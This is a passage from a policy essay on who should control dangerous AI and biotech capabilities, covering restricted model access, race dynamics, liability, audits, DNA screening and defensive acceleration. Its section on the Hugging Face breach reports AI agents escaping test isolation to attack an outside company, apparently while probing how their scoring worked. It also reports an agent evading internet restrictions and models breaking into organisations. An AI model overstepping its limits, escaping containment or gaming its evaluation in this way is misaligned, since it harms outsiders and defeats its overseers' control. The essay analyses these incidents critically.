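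The companies don't have sole control over their models. The US government cut off Mythos 5 three days after its release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the government later lifted its export controls and that Anthropic restored the model to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. A hospital in Nairobi therefore depends on an American company and the American government, without a vote in how either is run.

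### A club whose work benefits outsiders

Access to one of these models is a club good, because members can share it and the developer can shut others out. Members use up computing time, but the developer rations that by price. Members can use the model to produce a public good. If one of them repairs Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, everyone who uses Linux can install the repair, including people Anthropic would never admit. A repair to JPMorgan Chase's own payment system mainly benefits the bank and its customers. This difference is a good reason to admit the maintainers of widely used software first, since their repairs help the most outsiders.

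But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone confirms it and writes a repair, the maintainers accept the repair, and users install it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that across 65 open-source projects, researchers and AI models had identified 1,885 possible flaws and produced 661 repairs, of which maintainers had accepted 458, or about one for every four findings. The other findings aren't necessarily failures, since some may turn out to be harmless and others are still waiting. Anthropic describes the same bottleneck. Its first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, much faster than anyone could repair them.

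While a flaw stays secret, outsiders are about as safe as they were before anyone found it. Their risk often rises when the fix is released, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. A small hospital that takes a month to install updates spends that month exposed to a flaw that attackers know about.

Secrets can also leak. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, that several groups found in October with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The plan was to distribute the repair before announcing the flaw, but the news got out more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who had decided to ship repaired versions ahead of time, said one of the original researchers had told his team that something was coming in PHP. The team found the same flaw that night. If a tip can be enough for skilled people with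 good tools to find a flaw, a club can't count on keeping its findings secret for long.

Repairing software in a hurry can also do harm. Over six days in November, failures hit Microsoft's email, American flights, several banks and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reported that officials had linked only the NSA failure to AI. The agency had been repairing a flaw that people had found with heavy AI assistance. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*, the security expert Nicole Perlroth warned that attackers can now exploit flaws far faster than software makers can fix them, but said that what she was hearing was consistent with bad updates having caused most of the failures. The failures are therefore weak evidence of attacks by AI and somewhat better evidence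 that rushed repairs can break things.

### How long exclusion lasts

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once such a model matches a restricted one, limiting the restricted model to approved users no longer keeps the capability from anyone, and users can remove the open model's safeguards.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. On these estimates, the head start that Anthropic gave defenders on 7 April would have ended between early August and early November.

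Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly the flaws are repaired. Suppose that a program has 100 serious flaws that only the restricted model can find, that its maintainers repair 15 a month, and that users take another month to install each repair. After four months, 55 flaws are still open to attack, and after seven months, 10 are. If the maintainers could repair 30 a month, only 10 would remain after four months, so doubling the rate of repair would reduce the number of open flaws as much as three more months of secrecy.

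The window could be longer or shorter than the two estimates of the lag suggest. An open-weight model may match a closed one on a test and still do worse on a long, messy job such as breaking into a real company's network, which would make the window longer. Restriction may also lengthen the lag, because developers of open-weight models often learn from the answers of the best closed ones. But somebody could steal a restricted model or bypass its safeguards, and rivals could build similar closed models. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse.

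Not every defender could use this window. Open-source maintainers could apply for Mythos Preview from the start, but other independent researchers had to wait until 6 October to apply for a model of that class. That six-month wait falls within the institute's range for the lag, so some defenders may have waited about as long as the attackers did. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports researchers' complaint that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint grows stronger as the lag runs out, because refusing a capability to honest researchers protects nobody once criminals can download it.

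Since August, Anthropic has let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't give the model other instructions. This compromise gives customers much of the model's defensive benefit while withholding most of what would help an attacker. It relies on customers scanning only their own code, because an attacker could use a list of flaws in someone else's program.

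The argument for a head start is much weaker in biology. A software fix can reach a million computers within hours, but even the COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to approve. If a restricted model could design a dangerous virus, and an open-weight model could do the same seven months later, a vaccine would probably arrive too late. Restricted access would help only if it lasted far longer, or if people used the time to build the general defences that Esvelt wants.

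### Safety that customers pay for

A developer can also end the exclusion early by releasing its model to everyone, so its incentives matter. In an essay on the supply of safety, the scientist Michael Nielsen distinguishes safety that markets provide because customers want it from safety that benefits everyone.

A company that buys an AI model wants it to follow instructions and not delete company files, so developers have a commercial reason to build such models. Nielsen has argued that this work even speeds up the field, because it turns erratic models into products. But a bakery that uses a chatbot gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from attacking a power grid, and it loses a little each time the safeguard blocks a harmless request. OpenAI warned Astra's users that extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to security. Security professionals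 have been affected most, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

Restricted access is unusual because it protects the public and also makes money for the companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, and pointed out that selective access lets both companies keep hacking tools from criminals while profiting from them. According to Fortune, OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue. This revenue gives the companies a reason they would otherwise lack to supply protection. But they also earn more from protection as the danger grows, and their own models are part of that danger.

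Private control leaves a gap in protection for those who can't pay. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion of subsidised access over six months, starting in the United States and giving priority to water systems, electric grids, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. The programme will cost OpenAI less than $1 billion if running the models costs less than the listed price, and some recipients may become paying customers. The subsidy could still make a town's water system much safer, at least until the credit runs out.

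### The Hugging Face breach

Some of the people an AI company puts at risk are not its customers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

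OpenAI published a technical report in August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published their findings. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

The break-in was a negative externality. OpenAI ran the test to learn about its own models, but the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in that decision. Restricted access could not have prevented it, because no outsider was using the agents. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the agents. That is reassuring about the products, but it means a model can be most dangerous inside the company, during tests that run without those safeguards and out of outsiders' sight.

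OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It isolated its training systems more strictly, expanded its monitoring and held back one large training run until 28 August. It also built a test, based on the incident, that gives a model a very hard task and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

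A perfect score on a test modelled on the last accident is weak evidence that the next one will be prevented. On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models.

### A race between teams

A company may cut corners on safety even if it would rather be careful, because it fears that a less careful rival will build the technology first. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a simple model of this. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Team *i* has skill $c_i$ and chooses a level of safety $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest value of $c_i - s_i$ wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids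 disaster equals the winner's safety level.

Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where *e* stands for enmity, so a team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0 and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

When all the teams know one another's skill, the leader chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

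where $\Delta$ is its lead in skill over the second team. Suppose that the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so that the formula gives a safety level of 0.4. If the leader tried to be safer and chose 0.6, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, whereas letting the leader win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it would overtake. At 0.4, both choices are worth 0.2, and the second team has nothing to gain by going faster.

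Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they make it closer. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second by an average of one-third when there are two teams, but only one-sixth when there are five. The model then gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill, including their own | Everyone knows every team's skill |
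|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The outcome in the last column is always worse, which surprised Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners on safety than one that has to guess.

These percentages aren't forecasts. They assume that skill and haste count equally, and if skill varied much more, the leader would usually be far enough ahead to be careful. The model also has a single prize and a single choice, whereas real companies release one AI model after another and can slow down after a warning like the Hugging Face breach. It assumes that all safety costs time, although safety that customers want can help a company win. It may also understate the risk, because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, when a team in fifth place could still release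 an AI model that helps people make viruses.

### Pacing in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause in that situation only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the model, in which a team without a lead can't prioritise safety without falling behind. But if every company adopted Anthropic's new rule, only the leader would ever pause, and in a close race no company would.

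The argument for the rule is that restraint by one company helps its rivals. If the careful companies stop and the careless ones don't, the careless ones will build the most powerful models. Anthropic similarly argues that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. But every company can regard itself as the careful one. The argument also depends on rivals moving just as fast if the leader pauses. Rivals often copy the leader's methods and raise money by promising to catch up, so a pause would slow them a little too.

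An agreement to slow down together would avoid this problem. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is named after the idea, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

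Evaluators are the easiest of the three to promise, since a company can admit them without slowing down. How much they help depends on what they reveal. In the race model, publishing how capable each team is makes matters worse. Confirming that a rival has paused would help, because a company could then hold back without relying on its competitor's word. Amodei's first step would therefore be most useful for checking compliance with the second.

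Companies paused in 2026 without any such agreement. Besides OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, after disclosing that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. These pauses count against the bleakest reading of the race model. However, the known delays were small, with OpenAI's two weeks in the summer equal to about a ninth of the four-month lead that closed models have over open-weight ones, and both companies paused just after an embarrassing accident.

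The best evidence of restraint came at the end of September, when news broke that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within users' limits in internal tests. OpenAI did this even though competitors were close behind. But customers also want a model that stays within the limits they set, so the company had a commercial reason to hold it back. It would have been harder to shelve a model that served its buyers well but endangered other people.

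## Public ownership, private responsibility or wide distribution: who should hold dangerous capabilities

OpenAI alone could decide whether to release or shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and it chose to shelve it. People who object to this arrangement disagree about the alternative. Some would put the most dangerous capabilities under public ownership. Some would leave them with companies but make the companies pay for the risks they create. Others would spread AI and defensive technology so widely that no government or company could dominate everyone else.

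### One public project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He thought a start-up could not protect such a system from foreign spies, and that its use was too important to leave to a chief executive. He suggested that AI companies might work for the government as contractors, as Lockheed Martin does for the Pentagon. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

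Other people want an international project. In 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth imagined an "island", a secure site where governments would oversee the most advanced AI research. Companies could not do that research anywhere else. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar plan that year, in which only a body called MAGIC could develop the most advanced AI. Its member countries would ban everyone else from training models using more than a set amount of computing power.

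MAGIC resembles the Baruch Plan, with computer chips in place of uranium. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the data centres that hold them are large and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could look for them. But chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, and developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. The limit on computing would therefore have to keep falling, and each cut would ban more ordinary work.

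A public project would not compete for customers, so its managers could delay a model without losing revenue. Voters could also remove the politicians in charge, which they can't do to the head of OpenAI. A single international project would have no rivals, but separate national projects could still race each other. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, when every team's skill is known, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 (a measure of how much each team minds a rival winning) face the same 67% chance of disaster as two teams with an enmity of 1. Merging five companies into one American project and one Chinese project might therefore not reduce the risk, since rival governments may have more reason than rival companies to fear each other's victory.

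Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a related objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that China would respond if the United States tried to gain a decisive advantage, and might sabotage the project. Supporters of such a project can reply that the race between American companies may already look to Beijing like an attempt to gain that advantage. A government could at least negotiate for the whole American effort, which no single company can do.

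The danger of concentrated power is harder to answer. Today, a president who wants to seize power needs soldiers and officials to obey, and they can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this check. A national project would put that AI under one chain of command.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp add in *Democratising Risk* that governments often use fear to justify emergency powers, which then become permanent. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which led the United States to let the president alone order a launch. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for severity. This is weak evidence that the powers cause deaths, since a government coping badly may also be more likely to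 use them.

Public ownership might not bring the promised accountability either. Voters can judge only what they know about, and Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project until he became president. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) notes that lawsuits and most forms of regulation start to fail once the state owns the technology.

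Supporters of a public project can answer that a company could misuse the same AI, and that its executives never face an election. A public project could also require several officials, or several countries, to approve each important use. This is a fair reply to anyone who simply trusts companies more than governments, but a government already commands an army and a police force, so a company with the same AI would find it harder to take control of a country.

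### Making companies pay for the risk

Weil, a law professor, would leave frontier AI with the companies that build it and use the courts to make them pay for the harm it does. He regards the risk to outsiders as a negative externality, and he thinks companies understand their systems better than regulators do and can find cheaper ways to make them safe. His online summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains that American victims currently have to prove the company was careless by naming a reasonable precaution it failed to take, and "don't build the system" doesn't count. Weil wants strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody can show it was careless.

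Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. They could pay much more to insure against injury, and the extra safety might not be worth the added cost. This objection is weaker when the victims are people on another continent who buy nothing from the company and pay none of its costs.

*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposed making laboratories pay for the risks of dangerous flu experiments. An official American review of such experiments had estimated the chance of an accident in numbers but could describe the scientific benefits only in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other. The paper suggested estimating only the expected damage and adding it to the cost of the project. If an experiment has a one-in-ten-million chance of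 starting a pandemic that costs the world $10 trillion, the expected damage is $1 million, so a funder would treat a $500,000 project as costing $1.5 million. Scientists would still decide whether the research was worth the money.

Without such a charge, the public subsidises risky research. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains at Pirbright in England. Prosecutors couldn't seek damages because they couldn't show that any particular party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and shoppers bore the cost. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, considered two ways to set the charge. Laboratories could be required to buy insurance, priced according to what the insurer expected to pay out, or a public body could estimate the risk and charge them directly.

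Insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk, whereas politicians can pressure a public body. But insurance works badly for deliberate misuse, because a court might never establish which published paper a terrorist had used. The public charge avoids this problem because laboratories pay before anything goes wrong.

Both methods depend on the estimated chance of a pandemic. If that chance were one in 100,000 in the example, the charge would be $100 million, and hardly anyone would fund the experiment. The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, would allow risky pandemic research only if private insurers agreed to cover it. Farquhar and colleagues found no working market for such insurance, so Pielke's rule could amount to a ban, at least at first.

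### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

A company worth $100 billion that risks causing $10 trillion of harm faces at most 1% of the loss. If *p* is the chance of the disaster, *H* the harm and *W* what the company is worth, the company expects to pay

$$p \times \min(H, W)$$

because victims cannot collect more than it has. Suppose a safety measure costs $5 billion and cuts the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. It saves the world $100 billion in expectation but saves the company only $1 billion, so a company that cares only about money won't pay for it. Lawyers call a company in this position "judgment-proof".

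Compulsory insurance helps a little. If the company had to carry $50 billion of cover, victims could collect $150 billion, or 1.5% of the harm. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company and refuse cover if it took too many risks. But insurance can make a company less careful, since the insurer pays for its accidents.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance is most likely to reduce harm overall when it covers rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies for faulty products. He wants a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer owned jointly by the AI companies. He would not let a company meet this requirement by setting up its own insurer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

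Other proposals would increase the money available:

- **Shared liability.** In an article for Lawfare, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed making all the leading AI companies jointly liable for damage that one of them causes but can't pay for. If together they were worth $3 trillion, victims could collect up to 30% of a $10 trillion loss. Each company would also have a reason to watch its rivals.
- **Catastrophe bonds.** AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes bonds whose buyers receive regular payments but can lose their money in a disaster. The money sits in safe assets from the start, so it can't vanish with the company. However, the world's catastrophe bonds of every kind add up to tens of billions of dollars, well under 1% of $10 trillion.
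- **Government cover.** Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would have the government cover the largest losses and charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of its risk. He would spend the fees partly on safety research, which is a public good for the developers.

The government fee comes closest to avoiding the problem because, like the charge on flu experiments, it doesn't require anyone to collect money after a catastrophe. But it also loses much of what attracts supporters to liability, because experts chosen by the government would set the price.

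### Damages for near misses

Weil's own solution is to make companies pay for catastrophes that almost happened. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so the court awards each of the 100 victims another $20 million.

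The $2 billion gives the company the right incentive only if it knew that a lawsuit like this would come. If the chance of a near miss was one in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion for the company to expect to pay $2 billion. If it was one in 100, the award would have to be $200 billion, and a company worth $100 billion couldn't pay. Near misses therefore have to be more common than catastrophes by a factor of about

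$$\frac{H}{W}$$

That is ten near misses for each catastrophe in Weil's example, and 100 when a company worth $100 billion risks $10 trillion of harm.

Weil accepts that his proposal would not work well if catastrophes came with few warnings. He also accepts that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without making large ones less likely, and he wants courts to award near-miss damages only where the same precautions would reduce both. Estimating a catastrophe that didn't happen is difficult, but he points out that regulators have to make similar estimates before they have seen the system fail.

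American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, only for malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation are likely to be constitutional, and Weil's are 200 times the compensation. A new law could remove the need to prove recklessness, but it might not overcome the constitutional limit.

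The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how near-miss damages might work. Weil sees in it the same containment failures that would lead to the gravest disasters. A large award would have given every AI company a reason to isolate its tests better, but also a reason to hide its accidents. Farquhar and colleagues warn against penalising laboratories that report near misses, and suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums afterwards. The conflict is milder when an outside victim can disclose the accident, as Hugging Face could, but serious when only the company knows about it.

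### Auditors in Illinois and Washington

Liability applies after something has gone wrong, while audits are meant to find problems earlier. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that also promises outside auditors.

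| | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must have an audit** | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| **Outside check** | A yearly audit, from 2028 | An outside auditor |
| **Other duties** | Publish safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Internal controls and a board committee |
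| **Penalty** | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None |

The thresholds come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and the other duties from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A company can leave the accord whenever it likes, and Trump described it only as morally binding. In February, Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause, which showed how easily a company can change a voluntary promise. The Illinois law is stronger because the state's attorney general can enforce it. But its largest fine is at most 0.6% of the yearly revenue of any developer that must have an audit, so some might prefer paying it to delaying a valuable model. The accord also covers the whole country,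 whereas Illinois lawmakers estimate that their state makes up about 40% of the American AI market together with California and New York, which have similar laws without the audits, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

Under the Illinois law, developers hire their own auditors. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) criticises other proposals for the same arrangement. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies that competed for the business of the banks they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that a developer's liability insurer would make a better inspector because it would have to pay if it missed a danger. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 for the same reason, when electricity was new and buildings were burning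 down.

Weil's argument is convincing for accidents that an insurer can afford to cover. He concedes that for the most extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the disaster would bankrupt it. But he argues that better security and containment reduce both these risks and the smaller ones, and he would keep some public oversight for the worst.

### DNA screening as a test of self-regulation

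Companies that make DNA to order have regulated themselves for longer than AI companies have. Several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to check both the sequences ordered and the customers ordering them. No law required this, and the consortium now covers most of the market.

Their cooperation has continued to improve the checks. In October 2025 researchers from Microsoft and several partners reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed them. They had already worked with suppliers on a fix that caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Government rules would probably have taken longer to change.

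In a test described in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the fragments, which was legal. Joining a screening consortium therefore doesn't guarantee that a supplier will catch a careful attacker, and suppliers outside it don't have to screen orders at all.

Screening also becomes relatively more expensive as DNA gets cheaper. Suppose checking an order costs $10 on average, including an expert's time investigating suspicious ones. That adds 1% to the price of a $1,000 order but 20% to that of a $50 order. A company that skipped the check could undercut its careful competitors and leave the risk to everyone else. Free screening software, such as that from SecureDNA, a foundation Esvelt helped to start, reduces this cost but doesn't replace the expert.

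Governments had done little to close the gaps by the start of 2026. A 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover private buyers. In May 2025 the president ordered a replacement within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. British guidance was voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory, but the European Parliament and member governments still had to adopt it.

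Self-regulation has therefore improved the checks but done little to bring in companies that don't want to join. A national law could require every domestic seller to screen, and could ban imports from sellers that don't. Smugglers might still get round it, since DNA fits in an envelope, but they would be more likely to be caught.

### Spreading the means of defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distrusts control by either governments or a few powerful companies. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc: speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority. His examples include better air filtration, early detection of disease and software that programmers can prove is secure. He compared a world with good defences to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard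 to conquer and helped it govern itself locally.

Supporters of open-weight models make a similar argument about AI. Users can inspect and adapt such a model, and neither its developer nor a government can switch it off. A hospital in Nairobi that used one would no longer depend on decisions made in San Francisco or Washington. In a 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. He also thought that governments and large companies could use the same models to hold off smaller attackers, because they have far more computing power.

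This is most plausible for software. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and attackers and defenders use the same AI tool. The tool finds each flaw with probability *x* for each side independently, and defenders repair everything they find. The chance that attackers find at least one flaw that defenders have missed is

$$1-\big(1-x(1-x)\big)^{10}$$

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers find a way in |
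|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

A somewhat better tool therefore helps attackers, but a much better one helps defenders, because hardly any flaws are left to miss. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). The calculation assumes that defenders install their repairs before an attack. Restricted access is meant to reduce the danger in the middle of the table by giving defenders the better tool first, whereas open release from the start would give both sides the same *x*.

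It also matters how much damage one successful attack does. If 1,000 criminals each attack a different hospital and the defences stop 99.9% of attacks, on average one hospital suffers and 999 don't. If 1,000 people each try to release a pandemic virus and defences stop 99.9% of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

and that one puts everyone at risk. Giving defenders the same AI as attackers doesn't solve this, because they have to win every time.

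Buterin's best reply is that releasing a virus might not cause a catastrophe. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and cleaner air and better masks cut transmission by 70%, each would infect only 0.9 others on average and the outbreak would die out. An attacker would then need a much more contagious virus. This is a good reason to spread filters and masks as widely as possible, but a weaker reason to spread AI that could help design viruses if the filters aren't in place yet, since a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

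Weil would let victims sue the developer of an open-weight model if a terrorist modified it to make a bioweapon. But he accepts that liability can't reach every effect. If rivals learned from Meta's open models and the closer race made OpenAI careless, no court would hold Meta responsible for a resulting accident at OpenAI. He thinks this gap may justify regulating open releases directly.

Buterin also doubts that spreading defences will be enough against superintelligence. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he proposed liability rules and, if those weren't enough, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received regular permission from three international bodies. This would give a small number of people a great deal of power to slow AI down, but it wouldn't help them build a more powerful model than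 everyone else.

### Who may accept a risk for everyone

A company that pays for the expected harm of an experiment still hasn't asked the people it might kill, and compensation would be of no use to them. Undark's *Risky Science and Public Consent* (2024) asked two experts on a podcast whether the public should decide if such research goes ahead. Requiring everyone's consent is unworkable, since one person among eight billion could block a vaccine trial. Doing nothing can also put people at risk, for example by leaving them without the vaccine.

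In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp propose giving the decision to ordinary citizens. Policies on catastrophic risk would go to deliberative assemblies, where citizens hear evidence and discuss it, and would then need the approval of a wider public. Cremer and Kemp argue that this is fairer, because these citizens would bear the risk. They also argue that diverse groups make better decisions than small groups of experts, and that voters restrain extreme plans. They think voters would be very unlikely to approve sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's chances of a distant utopia.

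The evidence that diversity improves decisions comes partly from a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which varied groups outperform groups of the best individual problem-solvers. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the result follows from the model's assumptions and shows little about real groups. Her criticism doesn't affect the argument from fairness, because people can have a right to a say in a decision even if experts would make it more accurately.

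The public may also be too cautious. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people say this about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Weil notes that nuclear power has proved much safer than coal, yet strict regulation almost entirely stopped its growth in the United States. When people reject a small risk because it frightens them, they can remain exposed to a larger one they are used to.

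Secrecy is a harder problem, because citizens can't debate whether to publish a particular virus genome without learning why the virus is dangerous, and that information might help an attacker. They could still set general rules, much as the residents' panel in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did for genetic research in 1976. Farquhar and colleagues propose another division of labour, in which elected legislators would decide how much a death or injury should cost, risk experts would estimate how likely one was, and scientists would judge whether the research justified the price.

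Either arrangement would leave out most of the people at risk if it stopped at a national border. The Global Assembly of 2021, which brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change, shows that an international panel is possible, although it could not make any government follow its advice. A similar panel on pathogens or AI could tell governments and companies which risks people in other countries were willing to accept, but nobody could consult the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing.
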